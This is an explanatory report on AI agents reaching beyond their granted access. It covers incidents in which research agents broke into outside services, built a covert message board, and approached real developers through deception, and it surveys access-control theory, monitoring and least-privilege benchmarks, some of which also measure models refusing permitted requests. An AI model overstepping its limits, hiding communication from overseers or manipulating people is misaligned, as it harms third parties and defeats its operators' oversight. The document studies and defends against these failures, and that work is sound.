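A person can become an intermediary just by investigating suspicious code. Someone who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose, which briefly gave the agent access to the environment. The isolation kept the agent from reaching anything else through that person's computer.

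AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One person's refusal is weak evidence that the next person the agent might approach would also refuse. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, although a maintainer reviewing a stranger's proposal has more reason to be suspicious than they did.

It is also unclear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. In reasoning that AISI published, it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An instruction to leave real people alone might not have stopped an agent that made this mistake, but a connection that could not post or send messages would have stopped it whatever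 it believed.

One of OpenAI's agents also considered using a person. It could send email, and it thought of asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It posted the idea on the message board, where another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The first agent did not send the email. Wijk and colleagues point out that these agents were using a hacked sandbox and that the one that vetoed the email had probably taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The veto shows that the agents still had some scruples, but OpenAI could not have relied on them as a safeguard.

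### Why the agents went beyond their tasks

Impossible tasks have the strongest evidence behind them. The May note was about a file the agent had no way to get. In the July test, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

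(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An "unsolved" task is not always impossible, and hard tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find a message board. AISI found a similar fault in its own test, where a badly configured prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

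OpenAI also blames the way it trained the research model. It had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some agents earned rewards after using parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and the rate of such probing rose during one training run. In the July test, agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the board.

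The effect that better instructions would have had is harder to judge. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did on the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. OpenAI's agents had been told to use only one specified weakness in the target program, but they put great effort into getting around this restriction.

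In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. Both changed together, so the experiments do not show how much of the drop came from the instructions. Even after a hundredfold reduction, some attempts might remain in a test with tens of thousands of agents, like the one in July.

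Willison puts more weight on the network. He finds the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled cyber filters. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators did not authorize.

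Both views fit the evidence because they explain different things. Impossible tasks, training and missing instructions help explain why the agents tried, while the network and the shared services determined what they could reach. Fixing every broken task would still have left Artifactory open to any other agent with a reason to use it.

### Narrower access and closer watching

| Change | Who made it | Effect on what agents can reach |
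|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks may have no "direct or transitive" internet access, apart from a cached internet service | OpenAI | Narrows it |
| Shared services that agents can still use are isolated, restricted or replaced | OpenAI | Narrows it |
| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, with alerts to staff | OpenAI | Watches, and lets staff stop a run |
| Training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions | OpenAI | None, but agents may attempt less |
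| Finer network limits, and internet access only with a justification | AISI | Narrows it |
| Monitoring during a run that can flag or block actions | AISI | Watches, and narrows it when it blocks |
| Checks that tasks are solvable as intended | AISI | None, but removes one motive |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". AISI's experience supports this. The agents had been active since July 25, three days before AISI found the problem, though it then stopped its runs within about an hour.

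OpenAI staff had already received an alert on June 27, traced it to the message board and let the test continue. More monitoring would have helped only if someone had acted on the alerts. Under OpenAI's new rules, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitors using what it learned from that same incident, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Other agents may do something the monitors have not been tuned to find.

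Restricting agents' access does not depend on recognizing bad behaviour, but the restrictions have to distinguish between the functions of each service. If AISI's agents need GitHub for their tools, a list of permitted sites would include GitHub, and an agent could still propose code and leave messages there. The restrictions would have to allow downloads and block posts.

OpenAI's ban on transitive access covers routes like the one through Artifactory, since high-risk tasks may not reach the internet directly or through another service. The exception for a cached internet service needs the scrutiny that Artifactory did not get. In May, agents published files on Hugging Face through an earlier web cache, which OpenAI had provided for reading pages under central controls. If agents can see one another's requests in the new service, they could use it to exchange messages without publishing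 anything.

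## Computing the full reach of a set of grants

OpenAI's new rule bars high-risk tasks from any direct or transitive access to the internet. To apply such a rule, someone has to work out everything an agent could reach through its own grants and those of its intermediaries. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and its difficulty depends on how rights can pass from one party to another.

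### No method works for every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing a party might use. Each cell lists the party's rights over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

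Their "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could add a given right to a cell that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

The proof builds a Turing machine inside the table. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each position on the tape becomes a party, and its symbol becomes a right that the party has over itself. Each party owns the next one, which keeps the tape in order. The machine's current state is one more right, held by the party at the head's position. If the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the head is on X in state *q*, the table looks like this:

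| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, *q* | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's rule for reading an X in state *q* is to write Y, move left and enter state *p*. One command simulates this step by deleting X and *q* from s₂'s own cell, adding Y there, and adding *p* to s₁'s own cell. When the machine needs more tape, another command creates a new party. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict whether that will happen for every Turing machine, so none can answer the safety question for every permission system.

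The theorem does not rule out an answer for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, although they consider such systems unrealistic. A real computer can hold only a finite number of parties, so the question is answerable in principle, but the calculation may take far too long. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither in the main theorem. One is in a proof about the single-operation systems, and the other is in a conversion between two versions of the question.

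The paper also advises that before testing whether it is safe to give someone a right, one should remove from the table the parties one trusts not to pass that right on. Otherwise the answer will always be "unsafe", because the owner could give the right to anyone.

### Take and grant

In the same year, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size. This became the take-grant model, which Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out in full. It draws parties and things as points in a graph, and rights as labelled arrows between them. Active parties can change the graph with four rules:

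- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* has.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.
- **Create:** *x* can add a new point to the graph, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can delete its own rights over something.

("Grant" here means a right to give, not an entry in a permission list.)

Rights can also travel against the direction of an arrow if both parties cooperate. Suppose an orchestrator has the take right over a sub-agent, and the orchestrator can read a mailbox. The sub-agent has no take right over the orchestrator, but it can still get access to the mailbox:

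1. The sub-agent creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. The orchestrator takes the grant right over the folder from the sub-agent.
3. The orchestrator grants the folder the right to read the mailbox.
4. The sub-agent takes that right from the folder.

The direction of an arrow therefore does not matter between cooperating parties. If take or grant arrows connect a group of active parties, any member can get any right another member has. Bishop calls such a group an island. Rights can pass between islands over a bridge, which is a path with certain patterns of take and grant arrows that may run through passive objects such as files.

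A program can check whether *x* could ever get a right by finding someone who has it and then searching for a chain of islands and bridges that leads to *x*. Doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the search time. The program can search the original graph even though parties may create any number of new points, because new points only help pass rights along connections that already exist.

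The question is answerable in the take-grant model because the model's rules are fixed. In the 1976 model, a designer can write commands that carry out any computation, which makes the general question unanswerable. The take-grant rules cannot describe every permission system, but Bishop's 1984 thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, used an extended version of them to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and to work out repairs.

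### Rules for information

A party may also learn what is in a file without getting the right to read it. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives the example of two users, Baker and Charlie, who share a mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. A third user, Abel, has the take right over Baker and uses it to get access to the mailbox. Abel can then read the copy too, although Charlie may have meant it only for Baker.

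They add four rules for such cases. Each one lets *x* learn what *z* knows or contains, by way of *y*.

| Rule | Rights that must exist | Who must be active |
|---|---|---|
| Post | *x* can read *y*, and *z* can write to *y* | *x* and *z* |
| Pass | *y* can write to *x* and read *z* | *y* |
| Spy | *x* can read *y*, and *y* can read *z* | *x* and *y* |
| Find | *y* can write to *x*, and *z* can write to *y* | *y* and *z* |

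Each rule adds a dashed arrow, meaning that *x* can in effect read *z*. Later steps can use dashed arrows like ordinary ones, so the rules can trace long routes. Two passive things in a row block a route because neither can move information to the other. A program can search for these routes in time proportional to the size of the graph.

The mailbox is an example of Post, and so was the message board that OpenAI's agents made out of a package service.

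### Three listed effects become five

Suppose a coding agent's permission list allows it to edit a repository, run the tests, and send messages to a deployment agent. A graph of the whole system has more than these three arrows.

| Party | Right | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Read and write | Repository |
| Coding agent | Read | Test log |
| Coding agent | Write (send messages) | Deployment agent |
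| Test runner | Read | Repository |
| Test runner | Read | Publishing token |
| Test runner | Write | Test log |
| Deployment agent | Write | Production |

The information rules find two further effects in three steps:

1. By Post, the coding agent can learn what the test runner knows, because the test runner writes the log and the agent reads it.
2. By Spy, the coding agent can read the publishing token, because the test runner can read it.
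3. By Find, text from the coding agent can reach production, because the agent writes to the deployment agent, which writes to production.

The second step matters more for an API token than in the systems Bishop had in mind, where ordinary programs cannot copy a capability token as if it were text. An API token is text, so anyone who reads it can use it. The coding agent can publish a package if either it or the test runner can connect to the publishing service.

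The agent can therefore cause five effects, three from its list and two through intermediaries. The company could reduce them without editing the agent's list:

| Set-up | Effects without a human | Effects that need a human |
|---|---|---|
| The permission list by itself | 3 | 0 |
| The whole graph | 5 | 0 |
| Token removed from the test runner | 4 | 0 |
| Human approval for deployments | 4 | 1 |
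| Both changes | 3 | 1 |

Removing the token eliminates an effect, while requiring human approval keeps production within reach but makes it depend on a second party. The take-grant rules have no arrow that works only if two parties agree, so someone has to record the approval separately. These counts also treat the deployment agent as a tool that carries out any instruction it receives. Chen and colleagues, who count the parties each outcome requires, would treat it as a principal. Reaching production would then take two principals without human approval and three with it.

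### Android apps that lend their permissions

Phones had a similar problem fifteen years ago. On Android, each app has its own permissions, which the user approves, and apps can send one another requests. An app that lacks a permission can therefore ask an app that has it to act on its behalf.

In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues looked for this in 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They considered an app at risk if it had permissions for sensitive functions and accepted background requests from any other app. By this test, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

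An app at risk is not necessarily vulnerable, since it may never use its permissions on behalf of another app. The researchers wrote a tool that searched the core apps' code for paths from a public request to a protected function, and tried to exploit the paths it found. They built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five core apps. The Settings app, for example, turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off for any app that sent it the right message. The Desk Clock would sound an alarm and vibrate until the user stopped the program. The tool probably missed some paths, because it could not follow every kind of call between parts of an app.

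IPC Inspection, a proposed defence, uses the same intersection rule as attenuation. An app that receives a request keeps only the permissions that the sender also has.

In the researchers' version of Android, if a torch app without Wi-Fi permission sends a request to Settings, the phone starts a separate copy of Settings that cannot change the Wi-Fi. The copy the user has open keeps its permissions. Starting a separate copy stopped all the attacks the researchers had found.

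The defence also blocks useful requests. In the graph above, the deployment agent would lose its right to change production whenever the coding agent sent it a message, even if the message requested a release the company wanted. On Android, apps might have to request extra permissions to use other apps' services, so Felt and colleagues suggest asking the user for temporary permission instead.

IPC Inspection also does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply to its own request. The researchers accepted this gap because many apps would otherwise stop working. The gap would be more serious for agents, because a web page that an agent requests is a reply and may contain a prompt injection.

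### What an inventory would hold

Android apps declare their permissions and public interfaces in a file called a manifest, which made the first count easy, but an inventory of an agent's transitive access has to combine information from several places. The incidents of 2026 suggest what it should include.

| Item | What to record | When to recount | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Every key, token and sign-in the agent's programs can use, with everything it allows | Someone issues or stores a credential, or the user signs in to a new site | The service that issued it, and a search of the files |
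| Tools | What each tool starts, and where that runs | A script, package or tool version changes | The project's developers and the tool's maker |
| Services | Every function, including storage and sharing, and who else uses the service | The operator adds a function or another group of users | The service's operator and maker |
| Other agents | Their rights, and whose messages they act on | Someone adds an agent or changes its role | Whoever deploys them |
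| People | What each person can approve, and what they see when they decide | Someone saves an automatic approval or hands the review to a model | The reviewers and their managers |

Most of these changes happen outside the agent's permission list. If a company recomputed the agent's reach only when it edited that list, it would miss a new token in a project folder or a new storage function in a package service.

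There may be connections that nobody inside the company knows about. PocketOS's founder did not know that a token for custom domains could delete a database, but Railway, which issued the token, did know. A service's maker can describe what the service is meant to do but cannot list bugs that nobody has found.

An inventory will never be complete, because an agent with general tools can come across new files and services at any time. Chen and colleagues deal with a similar problem by measuring against a fixed, versioned list of outcomes. Giving an inventory a date and a version would at least let people see which changes came after the last count.

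### Review levels from declared effects

Part of this work can be automated if tools have to declare what they do. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe *L3M*, a system for running agents written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. L3M sorts what tools can do into effect classes, such as reading files, writing files or using the network. A tool needs a capability token for nearly every class it uses, and L3M won't build a tool that would bypass this requirement.

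Each class has one of four undo levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. The effect changes nothing.
2. L3M can restore what was there before.
3. L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the effect.
4. Nobody can reliably undo the effect.

L3M gives a tool the weakest level among its classes. A tool that reads local files and runs database commands on a remote server has classes at levels 1 and 4, so it gets level 4. The one exception is that a tool needs no review if a token limits the reach of every class it uses, because a person approved those limits in advance.

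| Action | Can L3M undo it? | Does a token limit its reach? | Review by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's own files | Nothing to undo | Yes | No |
| Write to those files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push code to a named repository | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch pages from named sites | No | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command in a sandbox without network access | No | No | Yes |

A second model reviews each call that needs it. The agent can then keep, change or withdraw the call, and a person decides only if it and the second model still disagree.

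Eisenach and colleagues tested how much agents could do under these rules on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Each set-up used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts per task. L3M agents solved 27.0% of the tasks with only tools that need no review, and 41.7% when they also had a shell. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. The researchers had not tuned L3M, so its rules may not explain the whole difference from Claude Code.

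Of the reviewed calls, 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. Review increased model calls by about 85% but did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. These experiments measured how the rules affect workload and task success. The case for the rules' safety rests on proofs about individual checks, and the researchers argue, but do not prove, that the checks work together as intended.

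The declarations also don't cover effects outside L3M. If pushing code to a permitted repository starts a deployment there, L3M still treats the push as one that needs no review. The rules also apply to each tool separately, so L3M lets a user give one agent access to both private source code and any website, although the agent could then leak the code.

The researchers suggest splitting that work between a private agent, which can read the code, and a researcher agent, which can use the web. If the private agent's messages to the researcher agent total a fixed *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits of information about the code can leave through the researcher agent, however many pages it fetches. A 100-byte message could carry 800 bits, enough for three 256-bit keys. The limit assumes that the agents cannot communicate in any other way, such as through the timing of messages. L3M does not yet enforce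 this limit.

### Forbidden pairs of rights

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a short-lived token for each tool call, unless the token would complete a forbidden combination of permissions. For example, a policy could stop an agent from having access to both customer records and an outside communication channel in the same session.

Before anyone uses the policy, a program checks every pair of rights. With *n* rights there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A customer-service policy with eight rights had 28 pairs, six of them forbidden. The program found no permitted pair that combined sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that the policy mistakenly prevented every agent from deleting a customer's record, because an agent needed another right before it could get the right to delete, and the policy forbade having both.

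AGENTCAP has other checks too, such as one that can require a payment's recipient to come from a trusted source. The researchers tested the whole system on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, with 949 cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. The last column shows the share of users' own tasks that agents completed while under attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without → with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed, without → with AGENTCAP |
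|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

These results do not show how much the forbidden pairs contributed. A separate test of the forbidden-pair rule included only two forbidden combinations, and AGENTCAP blocked both. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded did so because the policy had left a field unlabelled or an argument unprotected. Others only needed the agent to write a misleading answer.

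Banning pairs of rights can be too strict. A company might let an agent have any two of three rights (reading private records, reading strangers' email and sending messages) but not all three. AGENTCAP turns a ban on having all three into a ban on each pair, so the agent could have only one of them at a time.

The rule can also be too weak, because it covers an agent's rights but not what it has already learned. An agent in one session could read customer records and pass them to a second agent, in another session, that can send email. Neither session would contain the forbidden pair. Bishop and Snyder's information rules would find this route if the graph included the messages between the two agents.

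### Lower and upper bounds

A graph like the one for the coding agent assumes that every intermediary will do anything it has the right to do. This assumption is reasonable for the test runner, which runs whatever tests the coding agent has written. But the deployment agent may refuse a harmful request, in which case the graph overstates what the coding agent can reach.

The older models deal with this crudely, by treating an intermediary as passing on everything or nothing. Harrison and colleagues remove trusted parties from the table, and Bishop and Snyder count a program as passive if it is known not to pass on information. A 2005 model by Fred Spiessens and Peter Van Roy describes each party's behaviour as well as its rights, and calculates what can spread if every party behaves as described. For example, the model might describe the deployment agent as changing production only with a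 release that a build server has signed. The coding agent could then still request a deployment, but it could not choose what went into production unless it also controlled the build server.

The computed reach is only as accurate as the description it is based on. A cautious analyst would count the restriction only if code outside the model enforces it, and would otherwise assume that the deployment agent will follow any instruction it receives in a message.

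A shell with open network access connects the agent to every public service, and through those services to many other programs and people. The calculation then shows that the agent might affect almost anything, which is true but doesn't much help the company choose what to fix. The graph is more useful for comparing changes. The company can remove one connection, such as the shell's network access or the test runner's token, and count again what the agent can reach.

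Missing connections cause the opposite error. A graph that gave each of OpenAI's agents only the right to read packages would have shown no way for them to communicate, although they could leave messages by requesting made-up pages. The post rule requires someone to write, and nobody had recorded that a read request could act as a write.

The two ways of counting therefore set limits on either side of an agent's actual reach:

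routes someone has demonstrated ⊆ routes that work ⊆ routes in a complete graph

A successful test proves that a route exists, so demonstrated routes give a lower bound on the reach of a set of grants. A graph gives an upper bound only if it includes every intermediary and every function. Otherwise it can miss routes that work, while still including some that don't.

The Android study shows how far apart the lower and upper bounds can be. Of the 16 core apps, the researchers found 11 at risk and demonstrated attacks on five, so between five and 11 were vulnerable in this way. For the coding agent, suppose someone has used a test to read the token and publish a harmless package, but the deployment agent has refused every unauthorized request so far. The coding agent can then cause at least four effects and, if the graph is complete, at most five. A single unauthorized change to production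 would prove the fifth possible, but more refusals would only make it less likely.

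## Tests that look for unlisted effects

A test may find no unlisted effect for several reasons. The agent may have had no route to the outcome. It may have had a route but recognized that it should not use it, or never thought of trying it. Or it may have tried and been stopped by a limit. Most tests of agents can detect only one or two of these reasons.

### Whether a route exists

A tester can show that a route exists without waiting for a model to choose it. Chen and colleagues did this by carrying out the operations on their list of 599 outcomes themselves. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes thirteen experiments of this kind on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The researchers picked 25 mechanisms for which the documentation did not show whether code enforced a limit or the model was only prompted to respect it.

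In these products, each tool checks access separately, so the shell could perform a write that the file tool had blocked. A product could also report that it had stopped a task while the task's process kept running. The experiments confirmed the researchers' earlier analysis of 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and corrected it for two.

*ParseGap* (2026) compares the commands that eight coding agents authorize with what the shell then executes, and scores every agent against the same policy. The test does not cover reading files outside the project, so an agent would not fail for reading a stray token there.

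### Requests that differ in one fact

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognizes a limit when it has the relevant facts. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one field, so that the model should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it is right both times, so one that always refuses or always obeys scores zero.

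In one pair of tests, a user at a fictional consulting firm asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. A header from the program around the model identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague in one test and as an unverified outsider in the other. Other pairs differ in the list of what the user may do.

The researchers ran ten models in April and May 2026 and varied how much the models were told.

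| What the model received | Passed the pair | Carried out both requests | Carried out neither | Carried out only the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Also the source of each text | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Also the user's rights | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

When the model sees only the request, the two halves are identical, as with the two `npm run build` scripts, so the 5.8% comes only from random variation in the answers. Four agent programs related to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, also leave the model without a list of the user's rights.

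When given both facts, the models refused 86% of the forbidden requests but completed only 63% of the permitted ones. In a sample of 500 failures on permitted requests, 22% were refusals because the material was sensitive, such as HR records, regardless of the user's rights. GPT-5.4 refused nearly all forbidden requests but completed only 33% of permitted ones, while Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones.

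SudoBench gives the model the deciding fact, but in *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) the agent has to find it, and looking in the wrong place can itself break a rule. For example, a company's agent might be allowed to open a supplier's bank record only after someone has verified the supplier. If the agent opens the policy and the bank record together and then learns that nobody has verified the supplier, it is right to refuse payment but has already broken the rule by opening the record.

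The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs in a set of 100 tasks. In the forbidden halves of these pairs, 78.3% of violations were reads that came too early, and 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. The two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden halves. The two GPT 6.2 configurations rarely did so, but refused 32% and 45% of legitimate requests.

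Zhao and Lin chose some of these tasks by trying them on models first, so the scores are probably lower than on ordinary office work. They also wrote a separate set of tasks before running any model on it. When they told agents which checks to make, without revealing the results, success on the 12 tasks in this set that restricted reading rose from 31–86%, depending on the model, to 97–100%.

The models could apply a rule once somebody had pointed it out, but this helps only with limits that somebody has thought of. Crane, who believed PocketOS's token covered only domains, had no reason to tell an agent to check whether it could delete a database.

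### Predicting the permissions a task needs

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks. For each task, the model writes the permission list, deciding which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. Programs then test whether the task can succeed under that list and whether an attack can succeed.

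When frontier models listed the access a task needed, they often left out access that a step required and granted access that was unnecessary or sensitive. More reasoning didn't fix this, but made each model more consistently too broad or too strict. The lists improved when the model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model.

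These lists cover only files. For `npm run build`, a list could include `build.js` but not the server that the script contacts. (A different benchmark called AuthBench, in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), tests whether an outside check blocks calls with a changed amount or recipient.)

*Aletheia* (2026) finds unneeded permissions by experiment. It runs a task with every requested permission, then removes one, restores the original project and runs the task again. If the second result passes the same tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task.

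Transitive access may explain why an agent still passes the tests without its editing tool, since it could have edited the files from the shell. When either of two permissions is enough for a task, removing them one at a time can also make both look unnecessary, even though the task would fail if both were removed. The tester has to check how the agent succeeded before concluding that removing a permission reduced what the agent could do.

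### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use more power than they need when nobody has told them to. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task. Three of the tools have narrow rights and three have broad ones. For example, an agent could look up a calendar entry with a tool that reads the calendar or with one that can also open the user's email and files.

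The weaker tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their rights, such as a lost connection. With *U* for the sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out and *p* for a tool's privilege level, choosing tool *h* is over-privileged if

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*) for some tool *l* in *U*

Six of eleven models chose a stronger tool over weaker ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool much more often after weaker ones failed. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after one failure in 13, and after two in 35.

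Some of these choices are understandable, since an engineer might also use an administrator's tool after two failures. The benchmark counts them because a third, weaker tool was still available. The agent at PocketOS was in a similar position when a credential did not work, but the stronger token it found was not one of the tools it had been given.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models with each tool labelled by privilege level. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a more privileged tool until the agent had tried all the weaker ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege prevented more of these switches.

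In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the request, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of runs on the same scenarios without that statement. A benchmark whose prompts state the limits can therefore miss unrequested actions that occur when users leave them out.

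*SNARE* (2026) found such actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across four coding agents and five models. The highest rate for any pairing of agent and model was 11.9 times the lowest. The 19.51% figure does not estimate everyday behaviour, because the testing software ran the most troublesome scenarios more often.

### Approval withdrawn midway

An action can be within an agent's permissions when it starts but outside them when it takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests this with 18 tasks on local services. The agent reads an approval and prepares a change, then the owner withdraws the approval or alters something the approval depended on. Under the prompt, the agent may make the change only while the approval and its conditions still hold.

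In one version the agent receives no signal, in another it receives a notice, and in a third it has a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
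| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's filters blocked some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models because, without a signal, they could not have discovered 22 of the 36 changes. Rereading the current state would have revealed the other 14, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorized change in 8 of those. With the status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in only 12.

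No unauthorized change went through when the service itself rechecked the approval in the same step as the change. In two coding tasks, agents had to fix a bug and publish the result to production, but the owner had silently withdrawn approval for that. When the release service did not check the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. When it did, they published to staging in 11 of 12 runs. The instructions named staging as a fallback with its own approval.

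*Lingering Authority* concerns a related problem, in which an agent keeps the access it needed for a subtask after the subtask ends. A sandbox that allows a file for the whole run does not solve this, because the system has to withdraw the access when the subtask is finished.

### Coding under enforced limits

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measure what happens when limits do hold. Their Boundary-Bench runs 12 pairings of a model and an agent program on 89 terminal tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction:

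- The agent has an administrator's rights and open network access.
- It runs as an ordinary user, with no other change.
- It can also reach only 205 listed domains and write only in a few folders, and it has no way to regain administrator rights.

The operating system enforces the limits on every process the agent starts, and the agent learns of them only when something fails. At the strictest level, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points for every pairing, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Excluding the seven tasks that were impossible under these limits, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

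Agents seldom gave up on tasks that were still possible. The share of runs that stopped early barely changed (2.4% to 2.7%), while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

The strict policy blocked 21 domains that the tasks' standard solutions used. Only one task became impossible solely because of these blocks, since permitted sites offered equivalents for everything else. These workarounds were legitimate, but a company that blocks one site to prevent an outcome should expect an agent to look for another site.

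The benchmark measures how much the limits hinder an agent, not how well they protect anything. The limits also don't restrict reading, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could find and use a stray token.

### Routes the benchmarks leave out

| Test | Shell | Sub-agents | Signed-in browser | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SudoBench, by Siu and colleagues | No | No | No | Calls that never run |
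| DeputyBench, by Zhao and Lin | No | No | No | Simulated business services |
| AuthBench, by Yan and colleagues | Yes, for access to files | No | No | No |
| ToolPrivBench, by Yang and colleagues | No | No | No | Simulated tools |
| Boundary-Bench, by Davidovich and colleagues | Yes | Not tested separately | No | Which sites the agent can reach, not what they do for it |
| The withdrawal tests, by Santos-Grueiro | In the coding tasks | In one coding task | No | Yes, on local services |

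None of the six tests uses a browser signed in to a person's accounts, which Hossen and Wang and colleagues tested separately. Sub-agents also get little attention. Siu and colleagues sketch pairs for delegation chains but have not released any. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of variants in such tests, so three links that are each verified or unverified produce eight variants.

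### How many runs a test needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

miss = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

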